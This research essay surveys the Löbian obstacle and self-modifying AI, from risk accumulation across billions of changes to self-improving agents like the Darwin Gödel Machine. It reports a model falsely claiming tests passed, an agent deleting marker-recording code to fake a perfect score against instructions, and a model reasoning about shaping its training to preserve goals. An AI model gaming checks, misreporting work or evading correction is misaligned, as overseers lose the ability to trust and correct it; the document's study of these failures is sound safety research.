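The arrangement with a successor has to limit the harm its mistakes can do, because neither a copy nor a stronger successor comes with such limits. Copying can even remove them. A programmer who misreads a specification spoils one project, but 10,000 copies of an AI that misreads it may spoil 10,000 projects at once. With a much more capable successor, Weaver's ban on acting limits the harm from errors only as long as someone can evaluate its advice, because people who follow advice they can't evaluate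 are in effect letting the successor act.

An agent's power to withdraw trust from its successor depends on how the handover happens. An agent that rewrites itself leaves no earlier version to reconsider the decision, unless its operators keep one. An agent that builds a separate successor may keep the ability to switch it off, but a far more capable successor might prevent this or do its damage before anyone noticed. A copy of the agent would be easier to stop, but the original would judge it by the standards they share, so it would be least likely to switch the copy off when those standards were at fault.

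## Many self-modifications and the case for near-certain guarantees

People get by with imperfect trust partly because they can usually recover when it fails. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein worry that a self-improving AI could change itself a billion times, and that the damage to its goals from a single bad change could be permanent. This is the main argument for thinking that the Löbian obstacle matters outside mathematics.

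In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky writes that he wants to avoid a separate chance of disaster at each self-modification, rather than to gain a feeling of absolute safety. Even a tiny chance leads to near-certain failure if the AI takes it often enough, and he doesn't think testing can remove it. An evolutionary algorithm judges a program by its average score on some test problems, and a good average is weak evidence about a change that might distort how the AI interprets its goals. With mathematical proof, if the axioms are true, the billionth theorem is as reliable as the first. He limits this claim to certain kinds of self-modification at certain stages of development, while the changes take place on a computer chip that behaves very predictably.

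### How the risks add up

The risk from many self-modifications depends on the per-step failure probability p, the chance that one self-modification goes irreversibly wrong given that all earlier ones went well. Suppose for now that p is the same at every step. The chance that n changes all go well is then (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small.

If an AI makes a billion changes and p is one in a billion, then np is 1, and the AI has about a 37% chance of getting through with its goals intact. To raise this to 99%, p must be about one in 100 billion, the figure that Fallenstein gives in her MIRI interview. If the AI makes only 100 changes, one in 10,000 is enough. The table shows the chance that every change goes well:

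| Number of changes | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in a billion | p = 1 in 100 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 99.0% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1 billion | practically 0 | 37% | 99.0% |

The risk may also change from step to step. A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement pointed out that if the chances of failure are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, the total stays below 2% however long the series runs. If the first change carries a risk of 0.5% and the risk halves each time, the total never exceeds 1%. Another commenter asked why the chances should fall like this. An AI that gets better at everything should get better at checking its changes, but it will probably also attempt harder ones. A falling series allows riskier changes early on, but the overall requirement is no easier to meet because later changes have to be safer than one in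 100 billion. In the halving series, the risk is already below that by the thirtieth change.

A risk that all the steps share does not grow with the number of steps. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false, or that the designers wrote down the wrong goal. Either every generation has the flaw or none does, so the risk is still 1% after the billionth change. Yudkowsky's proposal amounts to replacing a billion separate risks with one shared risk.

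Steinhardt thought there were other ways to do this. He would first have tried a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Fallenstein worked out an example in which a civilization controls some share of the universe's resources, and if the share ever falls to zero, it stays there. Suppose the civilization finds a strategy under which its expected share never goes down. If it starts with 99%, its chance of never running out is at least 99%. Its expected share at any later time is at least 99%, and a share can't exceed 100%, so the probability that it is above zero must be at least 99%. This holds even if the civilization takes some risk at every step forever.

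Fallenstein felt that this mostly restated the problem, because it didn't show how to find such a strategy. Steinhardt replied that the restatement suggests a rule of taking a risk only when one expects to learn something that reduces later risks by as much. In her interview, Fallenstein accepted that the idea allows somewhat larger risks at some steps, but thought most steps would still need extremely high confidence.

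### A researcher who edits his own brain

Fallenstein meant her thought experiment about an emulation of Steinhardt's brain to show how hard such confidence is to get. The emulated Steinhardt needs billions of mostly small changes to become superintelligent. He decides which ones are safe by careful but imperfect reasoning, which starts at human level and improves as he goes along. Fallenstein expected him to lose his values, stop functioning, or decline most of the changes. The only way she knew for him to succeed was to use formally verified proofs for most of the changes.

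She agreed with Steinhardt that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into Löb's theorem, but argued that it isn't reliable enough for a billion changes. Formal proof, she argued, is reliable enough but leads to the obstacle. She added that if someone used ordinary reasoning to make a convincing case that the emulation would succeed, she would think the obstacle less important in practice. Steinhardt didn't offer such a case, and said that the safety of emulations wasn't really what they disagreed about.

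It isn't a catastrophe if the emulation declines most of the changes. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that many AIs would hold back in this way. What an AI does depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that an improved AI might be dangerous, and making sure the improved AI has the right goals. An AI that recognizes the danger but can't yet remove it has a reason to wait. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely, but accepts that some AIs might be able to improve themselves before they understand the risk.

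Waiting has a drawback, however, which Christiano considers in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. If a careful AI refuses every risky change, its competitors may advance faster while letting their own systems' values drift. He thinks people could leave this problem to an AI that reasons as well as they do, since it would be as good as they are at judging whether a design is reliable.

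### Tens of changes or billions

Christiano also calls the talk of billions of changes misleading. He argues that bugs aren't catastrophic before AI does most of the work of designing AI, and that after that, a few changes are enough to make the earlier work obsolete. Ten improvements of 30% each, fairly small for major software changes, multiply to more than a thirteenfold improvement. Even in the most extreme case, he thinks, one should talk about "tens" of changes. Developers can also save up small improvements and release them together. Waiting until they add up to 30% slows progress by less than a quarter, because the system in use always runs at 77% (1/1.3) or more of the speed already available.

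This is a good answer to the question of what people should work on now. But the goals of the last AI depend on every change in the chain, including those made long after today's work is obsolete. For these later changes, Christiano relies on later AIs to be better at managing the risk.

Releasing changes in batches also doesn't reduce the risk by itself. Suppose an AI makes a billion edits in 100 releases of ten million each, and every edit has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ruining its goals. Each release then has a 1% chance of ruining them, and the AI's chance of keeping its goals through all 100 is still about 37%. But somebody can examine 100 releases much more thoroughly than a billion edits. If the examination catches 99% of ruinous releases, the risk per release falls to one in 10,000, and the AI's chance of keeping its goals rises to 99%.

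Christiano doubts that the edits' risks would be independent. An ordinary software update contains many small changes whose failures are highly correlated, so treating their risks as independent makes the update look more dangerous than it is.

Only self-modifications that bring a new way to fail need to be counted separately. Steinhardt observed that nearly any form of learning is a kind of self-modification. By that count, a system that learns changes constantly and could make more than billions of self-modifications. But most of these changes follow from one fixed learning rule, and they share the main risk, which is that the rule is bad.

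### Catching and undoing mistakes

The definition of p includes only mistakes that nobody can undo, so better oversight lowers p. In another discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, a commenter objected that a bug wouldn't survive a billion rewrites unnoticed, and that someone might fix it early on. Others replied that this depends on where the bug is. If it is in the part of the AI that judges its own modifications, the AI may mistake bugs for improvements. Corrections may also restore an AI's competence without restoring its goals, because an AI has a reason to fix bad planning, which makes it fail at whatever it tries, but no such reason to return to goals it no longer has.

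Fallenstein makes a similar distinction in the interview. An AI can recover from a mistake in its image-processing code, so it might accept a method there just because it usually works. She doesn't think it could accept such a method for the code that checks whether future rewrites will keep the same goals. On her view, near-certainty is necessary only for this part of the system, though this part determines what happens to the rest.

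Christiano thinks that few bugs are truly dangerous. A dangerous bug has to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended, subtly change what it is trying to achieve, and then stay hidden because the program now has a reason to hide it. An AI's designers generally don't face an adversary who searches for the rare bugs that do this. Older versions of the system can also watch the new one at work. If the new version ever decides to deceive them, it presumably has to calculate when deception would benefit it, and they may be able to monitor that calculation.

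These safeguards are most convincing while the overseers are about as capable as the system they oversee. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* points out that correcting a modern AI system only requires shutting it down and editing its code. A system far more capable than its programmers might acquire new hardware or build other agents to act for it. It would also have an incentive to protect its goals from correction, even if those goals were a mistake. Later changes may therefore be impossible to reverse even if early ones are easy to reverse, so it is hard to estimate how many of the total will be irreversible.

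Backups can help with some failures. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* considers copies that each have a constant chance of being destroyed in every period. If that chance is 10%, a single copy has about a 0.003% chance of lasting 100 periods. With ten copies, and any lost ones replaced, all ten disappear in the same period once in ten billion periods on average. For the data to have some chance of lasting forever, the number of copies must keep growing, but logarithmic growth can be enough. In this example, it is enough to add one copy each time the elapsed time doubles, which means about 30 copies after a billion periods.

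A constant risk to each copy therefore doesn't have to mean eventual loss, as long as the copies fail independently. But if a rewrite damages an AI's goals, a perfect backup helps only if somebody notices and can still restore the original.

### How far testing can go

A system can also keep the total risk small over an unlimited number of changes without proving that any of them is safe. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests. One part of the system proposes a change, and another compares the new version with the old one on fresh data. The system adopts the change only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough.

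Each test has some chance of passing a change that isn't an improvement. The designers choose a limit for the total, say 5%, and divide it among the tests. Test k may have an error chance of at most 5%/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test and 0.83% for the second. These limits never add up to more than 5%, so the probability that the system *ever* adopts a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%, as long as the tests are valid. This is the falling series from earlier, but here the designers produce it deliberately by demanding more evidence each time.

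The later, stricter tests need surprisingly little extra evidence. Suppose a change raises the system's average score by one percentage point, and the designers want a 90% chance of accepting it. About 240,000 comparisons are enough for the first test, according to a formula from Wu and colleagues. The billionth test is allowed only one error in 20 billion billion times, but about 1.3 million comparisons are enough for it, less than six times as many.

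In simulations, a system that adopted whatever looked good in a quick screening made at least one bad change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The full procedure made none, but used about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary test with a 5% error chance for every change did equally well with slightly fewer comparisons, so this experiment didn't show that dividing up the risk was necessary. When the procedure was used to train an image classifier, the system accepted one change that improved accuracy by about 12 percentage points. It rejected a second because an apparent gain of 0.4 points disappeared on fresh data.

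This is a serious challenge to the view that only proof can stop risks from accumulating. But the tests measure *average* performance, so a change that improves the average and causes a catastrophe once in a billion uses would pass. Wu and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't cover rare catastrophic losses. To be 95% confident from trials alone that a failure happens less than once in 100 billion uses, one needs about 300 billion trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble the situations in which the AI will be used.

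No such trials are possible for the changes that worry Fallenstein. She wants to know whether a rewrite that an AI makes early on will still have good results after the AI has become superintelligent and spread beyond the solar system. Yudkowsky told a defender of statistical methods that he would happily accept a per-step failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ from any technique whose assumptions were true, but he expected the assumptions to be the problem.

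Like the tower of formal systems, the statistical approach may allow only finitely many changes. Wu and colleagues prove that the system will almost surely stop accepting changes at some point if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from each test can be. The standard for accepting a change keeps rising, so eventually even a real improvement can't meet it. To keep accepting changes, the system needs ways of gathering stronger evidence.

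### What a proof leaves uncovered

A proof doesn't remove every separate risk either. Fallenstein explains that one can prove how a program behaves on an ideal computer, but a cosmic ray can still flip a bit in a real one. She would handle this with probabilities and error-correcting techniques. Yudkowsky similarly suggested proving that the code still works if any one instruction goes wrong. Suppose a rewrite involves a million instructions, and each has a one in a million billion chance of failing. At least one instruction fails in about one rewrite in a billion, which is too often for an AI that makes a billion rewrites. Code that survives any single failure is at risk only when two or more happen in the same rewrite. If failures are independent, that happens about once in two billion billion rewrites, so the risk that remains at each step is small enough to ignore.

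Mistakes in the specification are harder to deal with. Amin describes a system in which a program may change the interpreter that runs it if a small trusted checker accepts a proof that the change meets a stated policy. In the main example, the policy requires existing programs to keep their meaning. The checker accepts a change that lets a number be used as a function that multiplies its arguments, so that "(2 3 4)" gives 24, because existing programs such as "(+ 1 2)" still give the same results. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The proof shows only that a change meets the policy, so the people who write the policy are responsible for choosing the right one.

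More proofs don't help if the designers specified the wrong goal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they did and a 1% chance that something goes wrong in the rewrites. The overall chance of success is then about 89%. Reducing the risk from the rewrites to 0.01% raises the chance of success only to about 90%, whereas halving the risk of a wrong goal raises it to about 94%.

The risk of a wrong specification may recur. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives the example of a system whose goal is to make diamond, which its designers define by the arrangement of atoms. If the system later replaces its atomic model of physics with a quantum one, it has to work out what counts as diamond in the new model. A proof that the new code meets the translated goal doesn't establish that the translation is right. An AI that revises its basic concepts many times would risk a mistranslation each time,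 which would bring back the separate chance of failure that Yudkowsky wanted to eliminate.

### Knowing one's confidence and being right

The per-step failure probability is different from the margin in probabilistic reflection, although both are small numbers that one might want to push toward zero. The margin measures how accurately an agent knows its own credences, while the failure probability is the chance that a self-modification actually goes wrong. An agent might know to within a billionth that it is 99.9% confident in its successors, even though half of them turn out to be unsafe. Another agent might know its credences only to within a percentage point and never approve an unsafe successor.

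Designers can also make the margin in Armstrong's rules as small as they like, as long as it isn't zero. Even if a billion generations each lose a margin of 10⁻²⁰, the total loss is only 10⁻¹¹. But designers can't set the failure probability by choosing a smaller number in a definition. In practice, the margin matters mainly when an agent has a strict standard. An agent that accepts a change only if it is at least 99.999999999% confident has to know its own confidence more precisely than that, or it can't tell whether the change qualifies.

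Christiano argues that an AI with the right values and well-calibrated beliefs would automatically be cautious enough, because it would weigh the risk of each change correctly. (A reasoner is well calibrated if, for example, the things it considers 90% likely happen about 90% of the time.) This is true, but good calibration is a much stronger assumption for extremely small risks. We could check an AI's judgments about one-in-10,000 risks against tens of thousands of cases. For risks of one in 100 billion, we would need hundreds of billions of cases, or a good theory of why the AI's judgments should be right.

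### When Löb's theorem comes back

Even an AI that needs a proof for each change faces the Löbian obstacle only if it has to approve its successor's reasoning in general. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* contrasts a military drone with an artificial general that runs an entire war. Engineers could use existing verification methods to ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. The general has to come up with strategies that nobody foresaw, so its designers can't list its permitted actions in advance. Such an AI would naturally trust a smarter successor because the successor reasons in a similar way and the AI's own reasoning is sound. If the AI has to prove that argument, it runs into the obstacle.

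The agenda describes the obstacle as the problem of how agents can have "very high confidence" in agents that reason similarly. But very high confidence isn't proof, and Löb's theorem doesn't limit how confident an agent can be that its formal system is sound. Christiano thinks an agent should treat its own judgments like those of a wise colleague, as evidence, which it might later have reason to reject. On this view, people trust themselves because they have seen that they are fairly trustworthy, not because of an axiom.

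The argument from accumulating risks doesn't require a confidence of 99.999999999% in each of a billion separate judgments, which evidence of this kind seems unlikely to justify. Suppose an agent is 99% confident that its formal system T is sound, and it accepts each change only with a proof in T. If T is sound, all the proofs are reliable, so the agent's doubt about T adds 1% in total to the risk, however many changes it makes. Yudkowsky was willing to accept this kind of shared risk. Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving that T is sound, but the agent doesn't need to be that certain. The chocolate bots of cousin_it and Payor rely on a similar assumption, though in that case the designers make it.

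The agent still needs a reason to think that its successors will use their proofs well, and nobody has yet described a general agent that combines proofs and probabilities in this way and can justify doing so. This is a gap in the theory of self-trust, but more self-modifications don't widen it.

The argument for near-certain guarantees therefore holds only under some fairly specific conditions:

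1. The AI makes a very large number of changes that nobody can reverse.
2. Each of these changes brings its own chance of failure, beyond any flaw they all share.
3. Those chances don't fall quickly enough as the AI improves to keep the total small.
4. The failures are too rare, or too far in the future, for testing to measure.

If all four hold, an AI needs something about as reliable as proof before it changes itself. The Löbian obstacle arises only if two more conditions hold. First, no fixed property that a checker can recognize captures what matters, so the AI has to approve its successor's future reasoning in general. Second, the AI has to prove that this reasoning is sound, and can't accept its formal system's soundness as a single, slightly uncertain assumption. This last condition is the hardest to defend, because a 1% doubt about the system's soundness adds no more risk over a billion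 changes than over one.

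## What the question means for deep-learning systems

No leading AI system in 2026 has to prove that its own reasoning is sound. They are all neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs score well. Nobody writes axioms into a network, and it acts without first proving anything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff knew in 2013 that their agent was nothing like a realistic AI, and people argued from the start about whether this made the agent irrelevant.

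### Toy models and trained networks

Jonah Sinick, the commenter who called the proof-based agent one of perhaps ten billion equally likely models of AI, also offered his own best guess. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he wrote that he expected the first machine with general intelligence to resemble humans, because they were the only known example of it. It would have many interacting specialized modules and no mathematically defined utility function. He thought safety research would be much more feasible once the design became clearer, and he expected experiments to narrow down the possibilities, as they had for the first bridge builders. The builders had trillions of combinations of materials and shapes to consider, but finding out that one material was too weak ruled out every design that used it.

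Yudkowsky replied that this argument would make nearly all past work on AI useless, since every program is different. He argued that ideas carry over from one design to another, so researchers don't have to guess the right design before they start. While trying to work out what Sinick had in mind, he mentioned the belief that safe AI would have even less to do with decision theory than logic-based AI does. He said someone might pick this up from popular books about "the wonderful chaos of neural networks", but thought it too silly to attribute to Sinick.

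Sinick was closer to the truth about how AI would develop. Developers built today's systems through large experiments rather than from a theory of ideal agents. They also built models that help develop the next generation without first working out how an idealized agent could approve its successor. But as another participant pointed out, nobody had said that building a general AI required solving the Löbian problem. Yudkowsky's claim was about AI whose goals stay the same while it rewrites itself. The success of trained networks doesn't refute it, because nobody has shown that their goals would stay the same if they rewrote themselves.

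His chess analogy needs revising, though. He argued that someone who can't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power has no hope of building a player with limited power. Programs now reach a superhuman level by playing against themselves, without anyone telling them how to judge a position. Training can replace knowledge of how to play well, but designers still have to supply the rules, including which positions count as a win. A self-modifying AI would similarly need a definition of which successors are acceptable, and nobody has written one for trained networks. This is a good reason to want more theory, though not necessarily a theory of agents that prove things.

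### Which assumptions a trained network meets

A trained network clearly meets only one of the five assumptions behind the obstacle, that nobody knows in advance what a more capable successor will do.

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and picks one. When it runs a command on a computer, the command is also text, chosen the same way. The model may write out a proof before it acts, but it can also act on a flawed proof or on none.

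A network also has no formal system to compare in strength with its successor's. It can reproduce the axioms of Peano arithmetic and apply them correctly, but it may classify a claim as true in one wording and false in another. A network can assert a sentence and its negation on different occasions with little effect on its other outputs, whereas proving both in a formal system makes every sentence provable.

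Under the standard rules of provability, whenever a formal system proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. Networks lack this kind of self-knowledge. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews the mixed evidence on self-knowledge in language models. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behavior better than another model trained to predict it. But Song and colleagues compared 21 models and found no sign that they had special access to their own judgments about language. Li and colleagues found that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

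In the derivation, the agent approves its successor's reasoning as a whole. With trained networks, developers approve the successor. They collect feedback, train a new version, test it and then release it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. The released model doesn't learn from its users. Models now do much of the work of building their successors, including writing code and running experiments, but people still decide which successor to release. In a sense they also approve it as a whole, since users will put it in situations that nobody has tested. But they rely on test results, and Löb's theorem doesn't limit how much anyone may trust a test.

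If models took over this decision, they might approve their successors too readily. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that Panickssery and colleagues found that language models can recognize their own writing to some extent, and that models that are better at this also favor their own writing more. A reviewer with this bias would err in the opposite direction from the agent in the derivation, which can't approve even an exact copy of itself.

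It is less clear whether training counts as self-modification. In the 2013 discussion, one participant observed that a calculator changes its memory when someone enters a number but never changes its rules. This distinction is harder to draw for a neural network. Training leaves the short program that runs the network unchanged and alters only the weights, which are data by the calculator standard. But the weights determine almost everything the network does, and a new set can amount to a different agent.

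### Test scores in place of proofs

Yudkowsky was open to some uses of machine learning. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of a discussion he and Muehlhauser had with Steinhardt, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Muehlhauser already thought the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Amodei asked whether a safe AI could include a vision system that Google had trained. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that if engineers understood its learning algorithm and it made no decisions. He was much more nervous about a program that mutates policies, tests them in simulation and keeps whichever worked best in the last thousand trials, especially if the policy also controls self-modification. Steinhardt thought anything that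 unreflective wouldn't work very well anyway.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system quite close to this one. The system keeps the Gödel machine's aim of a program that rewrites its own code, but it replaces proofs with scores on programming tests because most changes can't be proved beneficial in practice. For example, a tool for running tests sounds useful for a programming agent, but it may confuse a language model whose training didn't prepare it for that tool. Nobody can formally describe how the model will react, so proof fails here long before Löb's theorem becomes relevant.

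The system works as follows:

1. It starts with one programming agent, a short program built around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent can run commands, and view and overwrite files.
2. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection, and having many children lowers it, but the chance never falls to zero.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code.
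4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to 200.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The best agents could edit single lines instead of whole files, and could try a task several times and pick the best attempt. These changes also helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the search. With it, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5%. Newer models have since scored much higher.

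Two agents in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only higher-scoring children would have rejected both and ended that lineage. When the researchers kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, a bad modification made later progress harder.

The system also often ranks agents in the wrong order. An agent that solves 40% of tasks in the long run will score at least six percentage points too high or too low on about a third of 60-task samples. Wu and colleagues would require about 240,000 comparisons to confirm a gain of one point. The Darwin Gödel Machine can tolerate these errors because its agents run in a sealed-off environment and the archive keeps the earlier versions. Few of its changes are irreversible, so the argument from accumulating risks hardly applies to it.

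The Darwin Gödel Machine also avoids the question of self-trust. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes the original design, in which the machine can inspect and change its entire behavior, including the part that searches for proofs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model's weights, the tests, and the rules for choosing parents and adding agents to the archive all stay fixed. A parent writes its child's code, but a fixed program outside both of them determines whether the child is good enough, and any assessment the parent makes of its child has no effect on the result.

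### A perfect score with the fault unfixed

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had their system try to fix this fault.

The agent's code put markers in the record whenever the agent really used a tool. A checking function searched the model's own text for these markers, because a marker there meant the model was imitating a tool call. Each new agent attempted three programming tasks. It could score up to 1 on each for avoiding imitation, and up to 2 if it also used tools properly throughout.

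Over 150 rounds, one agent reached an average of 1.67 without cheating. Its lineage had tried several remedies, such as deleting false reports of tool use from the output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checking function detected nothing even though the fault remained. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they observed more cheating when the functions were visible.

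Requiring a proof that each change raises the score would not have prevented this, because the cheating agent's change did raise the score. The researchers had specified the wrong goal, but they could have required a more modest proof, for example that the new code still records a marker for every tool call. That is an ordinary fact about a program, and the cheating agent's code would have failed the check.

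### Rewriting the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine's successors leave less of the process fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the original relies on agents getting better at self-modification as they get better at programming, because they modify themselves by programming. An agent that got better at writing poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. They therefore combine the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, which can rewrite both.

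The resulting agents improved at programming, reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. They also changed how they made improvements, for instance by keeping a lasting memory and tracking their own performance. Methods developed for papers and robots then helped produce better agents for grading solutions to maths olympiad problems. However, the main experiments kept the language model, the tests and the selection of parents fixed, so these agents still didn't judge their own successors.

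Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, comes closer to the concerns of tiling research. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, so an agent with a modest score can rank highly if its descendants do well. This tests empirically whether an agent produces good successors. However, it covers only descendants the system has already built, not the much more capable ones that a proof-gated agent was supposed to approve in advance.

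The Red Queen Gödel Machine also lets the evaluators change along with the agents. Someone then has to decide what makes a new evaluator better than the old one. A proof-gated agent faces the same question when it considers a successor that will approve further successors. Tests can help only if someone trusts the ones used to compare evaluators.

### What an automatic gate can miss

Fixed tests have problems too, because an update can raise an AI's test score while lowering its true score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a series of updates that all do this. Suppose an AI can solve ten problems, but takes longer over each than the test allows, so its true score is 10 and its test score is 0. The first update makes it solve one problem within the time limit and lose the ability to solve another. Its test score rises to 1 and its true score falls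 to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5.

The gate can't detect the loss because the lost solutions always took longer than its time limit. This can happen without any part of the system cheating. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

They also prove that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else. For any gate that always gives an answer, one can write a program that runs the gate on its own code, fails its task if the gate accepts it, and succeeds if the gate rejects it. The gate's answer for this program is wrong either way. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help. Hiding the gate's code makes such a program harder to find, but the program still exists. A gate that accepts only proved improvements never accepts a bad change if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely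 many good ones.

Moser and colleagues mention the Löbian obstacle as related work, and both results use self-reference. But their theorem is about a gate that has to be right about every possible program. Fallenstein had already explained to Steinhardt that undecidability of this kind was not her concern. A gate can miss infinitely many improvements and still be useful, whereas the Löbian agent rejects a particular successor that it should accept, a copy of itself. Time limits also keep the theorem from applying, because a program that has to run the whole gate before it answers will run out of time. The series of misleading updates is the greater worry in practice, since it requires only a test with a time limit.

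### Models that consider their successors

What a model thinks about its successors can matter even if developers choose them, because the model's behavior during training affects what the next version is like. Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will shape future models. It sometimes considers that developers might train on its outputs, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It did this unprompted, in tests that didn't mention training or future models.

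They call this "update-aware reasoning". They worry that a model with bad goals could use it to behave well during training, so that training did not change its goals, and then pursue those goals after release. In the cases they found, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. Their best guess is that the habit developed from reasoning about the training process and how to earn reward in it. If so, the model may have learned to think about updates without having any stable goal to protect.

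Löb's theorem doesn't apply here. It limits what an agent can prove about reasoning as strong as its own, and GLM-5.3 isn't trying to prove that a later model reasons soundly. It also can't accept or reject a later model. It predicts how its actions will affect training, which takes no formal logic. The closest match in the earlier theory is the informal argument that an agent will try to keep its goals.

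The finding does weaken one argument for ignoring theories about successors, namely that trained networks never think about their successors. GLM-5.3 fits the expectation of a participant in the 2013 discussion, who wrote that designers usually build agents that don't reason about how they will change over time, but expected sufficiently sophisticated agents to have some understanding of it.

Such reasoning would matter more if models kept learning after release. Today, developers can make safety training the last thing that changes a model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that continual learning would remove this advantage. An agent might revise its objectives after reasoning about them, or pick up goals from other copies of itself through a shared memory.

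Researchers can study this without a theorem. In one proposed experiment, a model receives a list of principles and may change it. A fresh copy of the model then receives the revised list, and so on until a copy makes no changes. The final list is stable in roughly the sense that tiling requires. The experiment wouldn't show that the final principles are good, or that a much more capable model would also leave them unchanged.

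### Agents inside learned systems

Demski has a more general argument for taking self-modification seriously in trained networks. Another researcher had suggested to him that it might be easier to study systems with a fixed top level, where the AI can become very capable but its learning rule never changes. Current deep learning fits this description. Demski replied that if nobody knows what algorithm a network has learned, nobody can rule out that the network contains agents with opinions about recursive self-improvement. He also didn't think it would help to work out where training would eventually lead, because interesting systems take too long to get there.

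The other researcher answered that a good enough guarantee about the whole system would imply that any such agents were too limited to improve themselves. That is true, but it assumes that such a guarantee is available, and he himself thought people were far from knowing how to set up training to get one.

Demski's argument shows that a fixed learning rule doesn't determine how the learned system will treat its successors. Suppose training produces a network that plans well enough to run a company. Its plans may include building other AI systems, even though the learning rule contains nothing about them. The network would then need some way to decide which systems to trust.

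The Löbian obstacle would not necessarily stop a deep-learning system from creating a successor. Training rewards success, and an agent that refused to act without proof would do badly on most tasks. A trained agent is therefore more likely to act on rough judgments, and to accept a successor that it has no good reason to trust. Demski's theorems about expected utility are closer to this situation than Löb's theorem is, though they cover only very simple modifications.

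### Self-reference in language models

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang connect language models with self-reference through the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines. Von Neumann observed that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. The self-reproducing machine he designed contains a description of itself, which it both copies and follows. By analogy, they conjecture that an AI can keep improving itself only if it can simulate its own workings, evaluate the results and modify itself accordingly. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist if the simulation stops after a limited number of steps.

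Löb's theorem plays only a small part in their account. They say that these programs can do more than copy themselves but can't prove themselves sound, because the theorem rules that out. They also show how to set up such a program to match a Gödel machine. That version would face the Löbian obstacle because it would accept only rewrites it had proofs for, but a version that judged its rewrites by simulation would not.

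The limits that researchers find in today's language models have causes other than the Löbian obstacle. A model has far too many weights to fit in its context window. An agent built around a model may rewrite the surrounding code but leave the model unchanged. When models revise their own reasoning without outside feedback, they often fail to correct their errors and sometimes do worse than before.

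A language model's lack of self-knowledge makes the Löbian obstacle less relevant, because the conflict in Alexander's theorem arises only for a machine that knows exactly which program it is. But it doesn't make the model's trust in itself any more justified, since a model that can't examine its own workings may fail to detect its mistakes.

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies the classical theorems more directly. It states Löb's theorem for a series of formal systems and concludes that none of them can verify its own reasoning without restriction. That is correct for formal systems, but it doesn't transfer to a network that reaches its conclusions without proving them in a formal system.

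*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues from Rice's theorem and related results that no algorithm can certify the safety of a system general enough to count as AGI. It also argues that using a more capable supervisor to certify the system doesn't help, because the same problem arises for that supervisor and for any supervisor above it. But Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, as long as "safe" is defined exactly.

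### Cheap proofs and a fixed checker

Proofs have become much easier to produce. In November 2026, AI systems proved several long-open mathematical results, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verified them. Moser and colleagues also supply Lean versions of their main theorems. If models can produce such proofs on demand, developers could require one for every change an AI makes to itself.

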